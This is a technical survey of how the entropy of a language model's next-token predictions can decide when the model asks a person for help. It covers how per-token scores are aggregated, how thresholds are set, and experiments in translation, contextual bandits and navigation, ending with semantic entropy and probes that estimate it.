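# Using the entropy of a model's next-token predictions to decide when to ask a human for feedback

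## Next-token entropy and the three uses of human help

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how widely that probability is spread. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when dozens share it. Researchers use entropy to decide when a model should stop and ask a person, which it does when entropy is high.

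A *trigger* is a rule that turns an uncertainty score into a decision to ask or to carry on. The *threshold* is the score at which the trigger fires, and the *helper* is whoever answers. In a working system the helper is a person, but in many experiments a program or a second language model stands in, which matters a good deal when interpreting the results.

Much of token entropy's appeal is that it takes little extra computation, since the model must compute next-token probabilities anyway to write. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes it as the simplest uncertainty estimate because it needs only one run of the model and no second answer for comparison. Whether token entropy is also the right measure depends partly on how the human's answer will be used.

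### From probabilities to entropy

The pieces are called *tokens*, and they can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gives the example of a model splitting "uncertainty" into "un", "certain" and "ty". A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can produce, typically tens of thousands or more. The model takes in the text so far, which is the user's request plus any of the answer already generated, and assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and form the *next-token distribution*. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next position.

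Each next-token distribution depends on the tokens chosen before it. An answer about Cape Verde could begin in many ways, but once the text reads "The capital of Cape Verde is", a model that has learned the fact puts nearly all its probability on one continuation.

Models first learn these probabilities by training to predict large amounts of existing text. *Post-training* is the training that follows, typically fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on example answers makes similar answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those with high reward scores more probable. Changing these probabilities also changes the entropy that a trigger uses.

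At any one position, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary and p(v) is the probability the model gives that token. Claude Shannon introduced the measure in 1948. With the natural logarithm, ln, the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.05 each. The likely token contributes 0.9 × 0.105, or 0.095 nats, and each unlikely one contributes 0.05 × 3.00, or 0.150. The total is 0.39 nats, about three quarters of which comes from the two tokens with a combined probability of only 0.1. If four tokens have a probability of 0.25 each, every term is 0.25 × 1.386 and the total is 1.39 nats, or ln 4. Equal probabilities always give the logarithm of the number of options, which is the maximum entropy for that number. A single token with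 probability one gives zero. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 4 for the four equal tokens and about 1.5 for the first example.

Entropy differs from the probability of the token the model picks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which adapts both kinds of score to models that control robots, explains that a score from the picked token depends on which token came up, while entropy reflects the whole distribution. For example, if the leading token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats when one other token has the remaining 0.5, but 2.65 nats when fifty other tokens have 0.01 each. A trigger based only on the leading token's probability would treat these two cases alike.

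Entropy is computed only from the model's probabilities, so it can't show whether they are *calibrated*, meaning that a model that puts 0.9 on its answers is right nine times in ten. Computing it also requires access to those probabilities. Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that most commercial interfaces to language models do not expose them, so people who build on these interfaces have to use something else, such as prompting the model to write down a confidence figure.

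### One score for a whole answer

The formula gives one entropy value per token, and an answer may have hundreds of tokens. A trigger that acts on whole answers has to combine these values into a single score, usually their sum, mean or maximum. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gives formulas for the mean, the maximum and the mean over only the first twenty tokens. The table below uses invented answers in which an ordinary token has an entropy of 0.1 nats and a spike has 2.0.

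| Answer | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, no spike | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 10 tokens, one spike | 2.9 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| 100 tokens, no spike | 10.0 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 100 tokens, one spike | 11.9 | 0.12 | 2.0 |

The sum has the strongest theoretical support. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the token entropies along a randomly sampled answer add up to an unbiased estimate of the entropy over all the answers the model could give, if that entropy is finite. This is because the uncertainty about a whole text equals the uncertainty about its first token, plus the average uncertainty about the second token given the first, and so on to the end. "Unbiased" means that the sums are correct on average over many sampled answers, but the sum for any single answer may be far off.

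Summed entropy is a poor trigger because it would mostly select long answers for human feedback. A long text has more possible versions than a short one, so its entropy is usually larger even if every version is correct. In the table, the long answer without a spike scores 10.0, more than three times the score of the short answer with one.

The common remedy is to divide the total by the number of tokens, but this dilutes a spike in a long answer. One spike nearly triples the mean of the ten-token answer but moves the mean of the hundred-token answer only from 0.10 to 0.12. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", when Praia is actually in Cape Verde. Their score, which comes from the model's internal activations instead of its token probabilities, jumps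 at "Portugal", but an average over the sentence hides the jump. Averaging entropy can hide a spike in the same way.

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) works out this dilution for a related per-token score. Suppose one token carries information about the answer and the others fluctuate independently. The variance of the mean is then the sum of the tokens' variances divided by the square of the answer's length, so noise accumulates from all the other tokens while only one contributes signal. For example, if the informative token's score has ten times the standard deviation of any other's, the other ninety-nine tokens in a hundred-token answer together account for about half of the variance of the mean. The dilution is worse if the fluctuations are positively correlated. The sum has the same weakness, since for answers of equal length it is the mean times a constant.

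Averaging doesn't fully fix the length problem either. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) warn that dividing by length can overcorrect and penalize short answers too heavily. To correct for this, they fit a straight line of score against length over many answers and keep only each answer's distance from the line. But some of the length effect may be real, since harder arithmetic problems need longer solutions, which have more places to go wrong. For tasks like that, they add back the part of the trend that tracks quality, which they can only estimate from examples whose quality they know.

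The maximum token entropy preserves a spike however long the answer is. A trigger that checks each token as it appears and fires at the first one over the threshold is equivalent to applying that threshold to the maximum. But the most uncertain token may have nothing to do with the substance of the answer. A choice between opening with "Sure", "Well" or "The" can produce the highest entropy in an answer whose facts are all settled. Longer answers have more places where such a choice can occur, so the maximum still depends on length.

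One compromise is to add up the entropy of only the most uncertain tokens, for example the top 0.5 per cent, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) do in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*. They built this score to choose training data, and they count a high total in an answer's favour because they read a high-entropy token as a fork, a place where the reasoning could go several ways. When entropy is used to decide whether to ask a human for help, a high total is instead treated as a sign that the answer may be wrong. *LoRU* (2026), which selects or weights tokens by how their uncertainty ranks among their neighbours, reports that no strategy is best in every case, and one that is seems unlikely given how differently the three basic scores fail.

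### What a helper can provide

A helper can give the model something to learn from, such as a *label* (the correct output for an input) or a *reward* (a score for the model's output). Lam, Kreutzer and Riezler (2018) argue in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation* that a reward is easier to give than a correction. Training on this feedback then improves the model's output on later inputs. When the model chooses which examples people label, the method is called *active learning*.

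A helper can also resolve the current case by making the decision or correcting the answer. This helps immediately and does not require changing the model. Alternatively, the user can help by clarifying the request. Matsnev gives the example "find me a shirt", which does not specify a colour or size.

A human's answer can be useful for one of these purposes and useless for another. Suppose a model has to report how a tossed coin landed and gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, which is an entropy of 0.69 nats. Someone who saw the coin land can settle the case, so the model should ask them for a decision. The same answer is useless as a label, because after a thousand of them the model's entropy on the next toss would still be 0.69 nats. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it remains however much the model learns, whereas *epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's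 own lack of knowledge and could be removed by more information. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends ranking examples for labelling by their epistemic uncertainty but judging a prediction by its total uncertainty, since either kind is a reason to doubt it.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) argues more broadly that no single uncertainty measure is best and that the choice should depend on the task. It also explains why a single predictive distribution cannot separate epistemic uncertainty from other kinds. A model that outputs probabilities does not represent uncertainty about those probabilities, so measuring its epistemic uncertainty requires a range of plausible models, in practice often several trained models, and a measure of how far their predictions differ. The entropy of one next-token distribution therefore combines all kinds of uncertainty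 in one number.

When a model needs clarification, only the user can provide it. An expert labeller can't say which colour of shirt the user would like. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) makes this distinction between follow-up questions and active learning. A follow-up question goes to the user and helps with the current problem, while a label helps the model as a whole. The paper's example is "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries. If a model gives two countries equal weight and has the right date for each, the entropy at the token where the dates first differ is 0.69 nats, the same as for the coin, even though the model isn't missing any facts about the film.

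Entropy can also be low when a request is ambiguous. Kirchhof and colleagues note that a model may fill in the missing detail from its own prior assumptions. It then puts nearly all its probability on, say, the American date. An entropy trigger that works tolerably for catching wrong answers will therefore send annotators many questions whose outcomes are random, and may still miss a user who forgot to mention a country.

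### Why asking is rationed

A model needs a trigger for asking questions because answering takes people's time and their answers can be wrong. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a person who oversees several AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. They separately count the interruption when a question arrives, the time the person spends answering, and the delay while the task is unfinished. In their model, the person is available only now and then and takes one question at a time.

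Under these conditions, the decision to ask depends partly on the agent's own uncertainty and partly on factors that an entropy score doesn't measure. An agent with other work can be better off asking early, because it can do that work while it waits. If an agent asks a question it could have answered from old records, it may delay another agent's question that only the person can settle.

Some kinds of question also burden people more than others, a point that *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) takes from earlier research on robots. Kirchhof and colleagues observe that users lose interest when they are asked too many questions.

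The quality of the human's answer matters too. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct so that they can study timing alone. *Knowing When to Yield* starts from the opposite case, in which a user's correction is false and the agent has to choose between checking the world and asking the user about it. A user may also not know the missing detail.

Suppose a helper is right 95 per cent of the time. Deferring to the helper raises accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions the model gets right 70 per cent of the time, but lowers it by three points on questions the model gets right 98 per cent of the time. The harm from a wrong reply also depends on how the reply is used. A mistaken decision spoils one case, but a mistaken label goes into training, where it can affect answers to questions the helper never saw.

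## The basic trigger: ask when entropy passes a threshold

In 2018, Lam and colleagues built a French-to-English translation system that learns from ratings while it works and uses entropy to decide when to ask for one. Its threshold moves with the entropy of the text so far, and this movement largely determines which uncertain words lead to a request.

### A translator that asks for ratings

The translator is a neural network that writes one word at a time from a vocabulary of 50,000. It is tiny by current standards, but it computes a probability for every possible next word, so the entropy formula applies unchanged. Lam and colleagues first trained it on 1.3 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. To adapt it to news commentary, they then gave it about 9,200 sentences of such text and let it ask for ratings.

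After every word, the system goes through four steps:

1. It averages the entropies of all the words in the translation so far. Call this average H̄.
2. It compares H̄ with γ, the running average of the values that H̄ had at earlier words of the same sentence. It requests a rating if H̄ is at least (1 + ε)γ, or if the sentence has just ended.
3. If it requested a rating, it receives a number from 0 to 1 for the partial translation and updates the model. If the rating is at least 0.8, it also keeps the partial translation as a fixed opening for the rest of the sentence.
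4. It includes the new H̄ in γ and moves on to the next word.

The margin ε controls how often the system asks. With ε = 0.75, it asks only when the average entropy rises 75 per cent above its running average.

The update in step 3 uses two networks, one that translates and one that learns to predict the ratings. Roughly, the update makes words more probable if the rating is better than the second network predicted, and less probable if it is worse. Keeping approved openings matters because the system otherwise samples the whole partial translation again at each step, which can change the wording. In one of the paper's examples, "as individuals" has become "as people" by the next request.

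Suppose the first four words of a translation have entropies of 1.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 4.5 nats, and the earlier words don't change as the system continues.

| Word | Entropy | Average H̄ | Threshold 1.75γ | Request? | New γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | yes | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.75 | no | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.40 | no | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.225 | yes | 0.9 |

The trigger is meant to produce requests like the one at the fourth word, where the entropy is 4.5 nats, the same as for 90 equally likely words. But it also produces a request at the first word even when the model is almost certain, because the running average restarts at zero for every sentence and any nonzero entropy exceeds it. The end of a sentence also triggers a request, so the system asks about nearly every sentence at least twice, however confident it is.

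The first word's entropy also affects later requests. In the example, the fourth word triggers a request only if its entropy is at least 3.4 nats. If the first word's entropy had been 0.1 instead of 1.0, 0.45 nats would have been enough. High entropy on the first word therefore makes the system much less likely to ask about the words that follow, even if the choice of first word had no bearing on them.

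### Why late spikes don't trigger a request

Averaging dilutes a spike more as the text gets longer, and for this rule it is easy to work out by how much. Suppose that just before word *t* the average and the running average both equal *m*. If word *t* has entropy *h*, the new average is ((*t* − 1)*m* + *h*)/*t*. Requiring this to be at least (1 + ε)*m* and solving for *h* gives

h ≥ m(εt + 1)

The entropy needed to trigger a request therefore grows linearly with the word's position. With ε = 0.75 and *m* = 0.5 nats, it is 4.25 nats at the tenth word, equivalent to 70 equally likely words, and 8 nats at the twentieth, equivalent to about 3,000. At the thirtieth it is 11.75 nats, which is impossible because the maximum entropy with 50,000 words is ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. Under these assumptions, no single word from the twenty-eighth onwards can trigger a request, except by ending the sentence.

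The news sentences average about 22 words, so the requirement is impossible to meet only in the longer ones, but it is already extreme near the end of an ordinary sentence. It is milder when the rest of the sentence has very low entropy. With *m* = 0.2, the thirtieth word needs an entropy of 4.7 nats.

A lasting rise in entropy can also fail to trigger a request, because the running average rises with it. If the first twenty words have an entropy of 0.5 nats each and the rest have 2.0, the average entropy so far never gets 75 per cent above its running average within the system's 50-word limit. It comes close around the thirty-fifth word and then falls further short.

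The rule also doesn't respond to entropy that is high throughout a sentence. If every word had an entropy of 5 nats, the average and the running average would both stay at 5, and the system would ask only at the first word and the last. In one of the paper's examples, a poor translation containing the phrase "a round of jerusalem called a academic university", the system asked only twice, and Lam and colleagues conclude that the model was very certain. It may have been, but the system would have made the same two requests if the model had been equally unsure of every word.

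### Fixed and relative thresholds

The 2018 rule uses a *relative* threshold, which depends on recent entropy, rather than a *fixed* one, which is the same number everywhere. Lam, Schamoni and Riezler (2019), in *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation*, combined the two and dropped the averaging. Their system stops and shows its partial translation when the latest word's entropy is above 1 nat and more than 50 per cent higher than the previous word's. It then asks about the words in the partial translation with entropy above 1 nat, up to a maximum number per round.

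This removes the problem with late spikes. If the twenty-ninth word has 0.5 nats, the thirtieth needs just over 1 nat to stop the system, compared with 11.75 under the old rule. A stretch of uniformly uncertain words still doesn't stop it, because entropy doesn't jump from one word to the next. But the system can ask about those words too once something else stops it.

A fixed threshold of 1 nat isn't an obvious choice. *AdaDec* (2025), a method for generating code, learns its threshold from examples. It records the model's entropy at many positions where the correct token is known, then fits a logistic regression that predicts from entropy alone whether the model's top choice is correct. The regression treats the log-odds of being correct as a linear function of entropy, so each minimum probability of being correct corresponds to one entropy threshold. For example, if the fitted line were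 3 − 2H, where H is entropy in nats, a minimum probability of 0.5 would give a threshold of 1.5 nats, and a minimum of 0.7 would give 1.08. The fit is specific to one model. When entropy exceeds the threshold, *AdaDec* compares several candidate tokens instead of asking a person, but the same fitting procedure could set the threshold for asking a person.

With a fixed threshold, the number of requests depends on the model. If training lowers the model's entropy, requests become rarer, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes. A percentile threshold keeps the number of requests roughly constant. *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for agents that move through buildings following spoken-style instructions, such as to go to the dining room and find a particular table. The entropy is over the agent's possible moves instead of tokens. After each route, the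 method computes how much the entropy varied and compares this with the variation on the last 150 routes. In unfamiliar buildings, it requests feedback if the variation is above the 30th percentile of those routes, which should select about 70 per cent of routes. One agent made 2,475 requests over 3,522 routes, or 70 per cent.

This makes the helper's workload predictable, but some routes will always be above the 30th percentile of recent ones, so the agent would keep asking at the same rate even if it learned to navigate perfectly or suddenly became lost everywhere.

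A system can also compare entropy only at similar places in a text. *Guided-RLVR* (2026), a method for training language models, checks entropy only after punctuation marks. It triggers an intervention only when the entropy exceeds the highest of the last three values at such positions by a margin that grows during training, and a minimum number of tokens have passed since the last intervention. The trigger calls a software controller, not a person. Restricting the comparison in this way seems sensible for human requests too, because the first word of a sentence often has many acceptable options, so its entropy would look unusually high compared with the middle of the previous sentence.

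Relative thresholds suit texts whose normal entropy varies, but they can miss a model that is uncertain about everything. Fixed thresholds catch that case but have to be set again for each model. The 2019 translator uses a relative rule to decide when to stop and a fixed one to decide what to ask about, which covers more cases than either would alone.

### What the translation experiments measured

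No translator rated anything in the 2018 experiments. A program simulated the ratings by comparing each partial translation with the opening of a human reference translation of the same length. It used chrF, a score for how many short strings of characters two texts share. Lam and colleagues also used chrF to evaluate the finished system, along with BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. On validation data, they varied the margin ε and got these results:

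| ε | Requests per sentence | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | 61.86 | 25.54 |
| 0.25 | 11.1 | 62.15 | 25.84 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 61.95 | 25.46 |
| 0.75 | 4.9 | 62.15 | 25.07 |

Raising ε from 0 to 0.75 cut requests by more than two thirds, while chrF rose by 0.29 and BLEU fell by 0.47. About two requests per sentence are automatic, at the first word and the end, so the entropy rule triggers roughly fourteen requests per sentence at ε = 0 and three at ε = 0.75.

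The results would look much the same whether the rule kept the most useful requests or most requests were redundant and the system could have dropped any eleven of them. In the paper's first example, the system asked eight times during a 17-token sentence, and the first seven partial translations all got a perfect rating. Those ratings let the system keep its opening words but didn't correct anything.

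On test data, BLEU rose from 24.77 before the ratings to 26.95 after, and chrF rose from 61.30 to 63.34. A comparison system that received one rating per finished sentence reached a BLEU of 25.32. The system with the entropy trigger did better, but this could be because it received about five times as many ratings or because it could reuse approved openings.

Keeping the requests at the first and last words and placing the other three at random would isolate the effect of entropy. Lam and colleagues did not run this comparison in 2018, and the 2019 paper has no random control either. In that paper, BLEU for French to English rose from 24.70 to 28.16 when a simulated translator could only keep or delete words, and to 28.52 when it could also replace them. Training on complete reference translations gave 29.10. Partial feedback achieved most of that improvement, which is a good result, but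 the keep-or-delete version needed 13.7 judgements per sentence, and the sentences averaged about 23 words. With over half the words covered, random selection might have done nearly as well.

The simulated translator also made mistakes that a person would not make. It rejected "amount" as a translation of the German "Menge" because the reference had "quantity". The system then tried "volume" and finally "supply", both of which are worse.

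*Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2019) gives some reason to doubt that choosing the right sentences matters much in translation. It trained a second network to decide whether each sentence should get a full correction, markings of its correct parts, or no human input. This did better than correcting a fixed share of sentences with the highest average token entropy. But the network's choices closely resembled those of a simple rule based only on how well each kind of feedback had worked so far, not on the sentence itself. The mix of feedback apparently mattered more than which sentences received it. The experiments used a simulated translator, and the network could request kinds of feedback that took less effort than those available to the entropy method, so they don't directly compare entropy with random selection.

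### The contextual-bandit study and its regret bound

*Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025) uses a fixed threshold in a simpler setting. In a contextual bandit problem, a program repeatedly sees a situation, chooses an action, and finds out the reward for that action only. A typical example is recommending an article to each visitor to a website. The program asks an expert when the entropy over the available actions exceeds a threshold, which Seraj and colleagues chose by trying different values.

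Seraj and colleagues tested two kinds of feedback, one in which the expert recommends an action and one in which the expert's feedback changes the reward the program learns from. They simulated the expert, which let them vary how often it was right. The programs asked for feedback in under 30 per cent of steps.

Better experts often led to worse results, which is hard to explain if the program benefits mainly from the expert's knowledge. Bad advice may make the program try actions it would otherwise have neglected and learn from the rewards. If so, random exploration might provide some of the same benefit without an expert. The study didn't test requests made at random times, so it can't show how much the timing contributed.

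Seraj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on *regret*, the total reward a program loses compared with always choosing the best action. The bound depends on the trigger only through *p*, the share of steps on which the program asks. A program that asks at random on 30 per cent of steps has the same *p*, and therefore the same bound, as one that asks on the 30 per cent with the highest entropy. The bound therefore can't show that entropy is the better trigger, so it doesn't make up for the missing experiment.

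The gain from asking depends on the program's accuracy on the steps where it asks, which *p* doesn't include. Suppose a program is right 80 per cent of the time, follows the expert whenever it asks, and has an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time on every kind of step. Asking at random on 30 per cent of steps raises accuracy by 0.3 × 15, or 4.5 percentage points. If an entropy trigger selects the same share of steps, and the program is right on only 60 per cent of them, the gain is 0.3 × 35, or 10.5 points. If the program is right on 80 per cent of them, the trigger does no better than asking at random.

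The bound also appears too small when the expert is fallible. If the program always follows an expert who is wrong on a fixed share of steps, its losses grow in proportion to the number of steps, so a valid bound has to grow at least as fast. For example, if the program asks on 30 per cent of steps and the expert is wrong a tenth of the time, bad advice causes about 300 mistakes in 10,000 steps and about 600 in 20,000.

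*MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) also uses uncertainty to decide when a contextual bandit should consult a person, aiming to avoid harmful experiments in high-stakes decisions. The paper analyses both the regret and the number of requests. Even so, to show that a trigger beats random requests, one must either assume where the program makes its mistakes or measure this in an experiment.

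### Comparisons with random requests

Wu (2021), in *Reinforced Natural Language Interfaces via Entropy Decomposition*, ran such an experiment using a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same two images, each showing an object against a coloured background. Only the speaker knows which image is the target, and it has to describe that image so that the listener can pick it out. Both players are programs during training. When the entropy of the speaker's message exceeds a threshold, the system asks a person how they would describe the target image and trains the speaker on the answer.

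As a control, Wu selected images at random with a probability of 20 per cent. For the same number of human descriptions, selecting by entropy gave messages with higher BLEU scores, meaning they were closer to human descriptions. This is direct evidence that entropy can identify more useful training examples than chance, but it comes from one small game, and Wu reports the difference only as a graph.

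Wu's formula for the trigger uses the entropy of a single word, but the experiments must have used the entropy of whole messages, because the thresholds were 20, 30 and 40, and the maximum for one word from the speaker's 9,490-word vocabulary is about 9.2 nats. To reach 20 nats, a message of 15 words, the longest allowed, needs an average of 1.3 nats per word, while a five-word message needs 4, so the trigger favoured asking about long messages.

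Wu also varied the threshold and tested the resulting speakers with human listeners:

| Threshold | BLEU (0 to 1) | Human listeners' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.535 | 86.3% |
| 30 | 0.514 | 79.1% |
| 40 | 0.472 | 70.2% |
| No human descriptions | 0 | 50.0% |

A lower threshold means more requests for human descriptions, and people understood the resulting speaker better. When the speaker was trained without any human descriptions, people did no better than guessing. But the program that served as listener during training did best with the highest threshold, succeeding 77 per cent of the time. Wu suggests that more training on human descriptions kept changing the speaker's messages, which made them harder for the listener program to learn. Testing only with that program would have made the threshold that worked worst for people look best.

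Other experiments suggest that even random requests can be very effective. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) trained programs on simple games and on a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes. After each attempt, the program asked simulated trainers about either random actions or the actions with the highest entropy. Entropy here measured doubt about whether an action was the best one available.

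Using entropy to decide when to ask for feedback worked better than asking at random in all nine tests, but asking at random still gave 71 to 99 per cent of entropy's improvement over no feedback. In a taxi game with many good routes, the scores were 201.3 without feedback, 209.2 with random requests and 209.8 with entropy. Erskine and colleagues suggest that entropy can be high without any need for help when several actions are equally good. Entropy's advantage was larger when success depended on a few critical moves. For a simulated adult with diabetes, blood glucose stayed in the healthy range 60.6 per cent of the time without feedback, 80.4 per cent with random requests and 88.6 per cent with entropy.

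The navigation experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues show a larger benefit, and they kept the number of requests equal. Their method first selects routes by how much the entropy varied, then asks whether one particular step on each route was helpful. A program simulated the answers by checking whether the step brought the agent closer to its goal. When people judged 90 of these steps, they agreed with the program on 78.9 per cent. Replacing either selection with a random one gave these results in unfamiliar buildings:

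| Routes | Steps | Agent reached its goal |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | No feedback | 47.0% |
| Random | Random | 56.8% |
| Selected by entropy | Random | 57.7% |
| Random | Selected by entropy | 63.2% |
| Selected by entropy | Selected by entropy | 68.3% |

Random requests produced a little under half of the total improvement. Selecting attempts by entropy added only about one percentage point when the step was random, but five when it was well chosen. Choosing the right step to ask about seems to matter more here than choosing the right attempt.

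Asking about the step with the highest entropy gave a success rate of 64.0 per cent, compared with 68.3 for the full method, which asks about the step where entropy is most sensitive to small changes in the agent's scores for its possible moves. This sensitivity is zero both when the agent is certain and when it scores all moves equally. Wang, Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation specific to how their agents learn. After negative feedback, training pushes up the entropy at that step, so the feedback changes almost nothing if the entropy is already near its maximum.

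## What high entropy can mean: wording, chance, ignorance or an unclear request

An entropy trigger is useful only if high entropy shows where a person's answer would help. Entropy can be high because the same answer can be worded in several ways, because many different outputs would be acceptable, because the model lacks a fact, or because the request is unclear. What a person can add depends on the cause.

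### Four causes and what a person could add

Next-token entropy can be high when only the wording is uncertain. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that a model split between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" isn't uncertain in any important sense. If each version has a probability of one half, the entropy at the first token is 0.69 nats, which would trigger a request for feedback if the threshold were low. The answer would help only if the person cares about style.

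Other texts can have several acceptable continuations that differ in meaning. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, give the opening "Vänern is", which could lead to a description of the lake, its location or its size. Asking a person to pick one helps if they have a preference about what the text should cover. But their choice makes a poor label because the next person might pick another. Pure chance is the extreme case, since nobody can improve on a 50 per cent prediction before a coin toss.

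If the text instead reads "Vänern is the largest lake in", it has essentially one right continuation, and a model that splits its probability between countries lacks the fact. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give a harder example. When they asked Llama 2 Chat what the stard10 protein does, its sampled answers varied between regulating cell migration, cell division and lipid metabolism. The reference answer is that it transfers lipids. Someone who knows this can give the right answer, which is also a good label. But that takes a biologist, and the user who asked the question probably isn't one.

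When a request is unclear, such as one for the release date of "the Harry Potter film", only the user can clarify it. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) quotes the question "The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is?" The answer is mafic rock for the oceanic crust and granite for the continental crust. A model that has learned both facts may still split its probability between the two answers.

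All four cases can produce exactly the same entropy, and they can occur together in one answer.

### Semantic entropy

Differences of wording are the easiest to remove. Kuhn and colleagues do this by computing entropy over the meanings of whole answers, which they call *semantic entropy*. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. A small language model trained to recognise entailment checks both directions. It reads the question along with each answer, because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything.
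3. Add up the probability in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose five of ten samples read "Paris", three read "It is Paris" and two read "Lyon". If each distinct string is counted separately, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32 nats, for an entropy of 1.03 nats. If the samples are grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.18 + 0.32, or 0.50 nats. A trigger with a threshold of 0.8 nats would fire on the string entropy but not on the meaning entropy.

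The difference of 0.53 nats is the uncertainty about wording. The eight answers that name Paris split five to three between two wordings, which gives an entropy of 0.66 nats. Those answers make up 80 per cent of the total, so they contribute 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.53 nats. Grouping answers by meaning removes this uncertainty, or removes nothing if every answer has its own meaning, so semantic entropy is never higher than the entropy over strings.

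The example uses each group's share of the samples as its probability. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this shortcut for models whose token probabilities they couldn't see. It performs about as well as the full version and works with the many commercial interfaces that return only text. But it is coarse. If a model gives a second answer 10 per cent of the time, ten samples will all miss it about 35 per cent of the time, and the semantic entropy will then be zero.

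The method depends on grouping answers correctly. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found the entailment test right for 92.7 per cent on a set of trivia questions and 95.5 per cent on a set of conversational questions. Some of its mistakes come from requiring entailment in both directions. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB's digital service was launched, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers in two groups and treated the model as uncertain. For most purposes the two answers agree, but the difference matters to someone who needs the exact day.

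Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy identifies wrong answers, using models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four sets of factual questions and one of arithmetic problems. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. That baseline also uses ten samples and the probabilities of whole answers, so the improvement can be attributed to grouping answers by meaning rather than to sampling. The comparison doesn't show how semantic entropy performs against token scores, which take less compute because a trigger can read them off a single answer.

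Long texts need an extra step. If a model writes a biography twice, one version may turn to the subject's family where the other turns to their career, so the sentences will differ in meaning even if none of the facts are in doubt. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into factual claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. A claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its questions. This removes uncertainty about the order of the facts, a mild form of having many acceptable outputs, but it takes many more runs of the model.

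### Estimating semantic entropy from one run

Sampling five to ten answers takes about five to ten times as much computation for every question, including those where the trigger doesn't fire. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by training a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers the model computes internally at each token. The classifier is a linear probe, meaning it only takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability.

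To train the probe, they sampled ten answers to each of many questions, computed the semantic entropy for each question, and labeled it high or low. They saved a hidden state from one further answer to each question, and the probe learned to predict the label from that state. Nobody had to judge which answers were correct, so the training questions can come from almost any source.

The probe also works, though slightly less well, on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. A trigger could then have the model ask the person straight away instead of writing a doubtful answer first.

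In one experiment, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's predictions of entropy also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages. Most of the entropy on these questions came from missing facts, which the passage supplied much as a knowledgeable person would.

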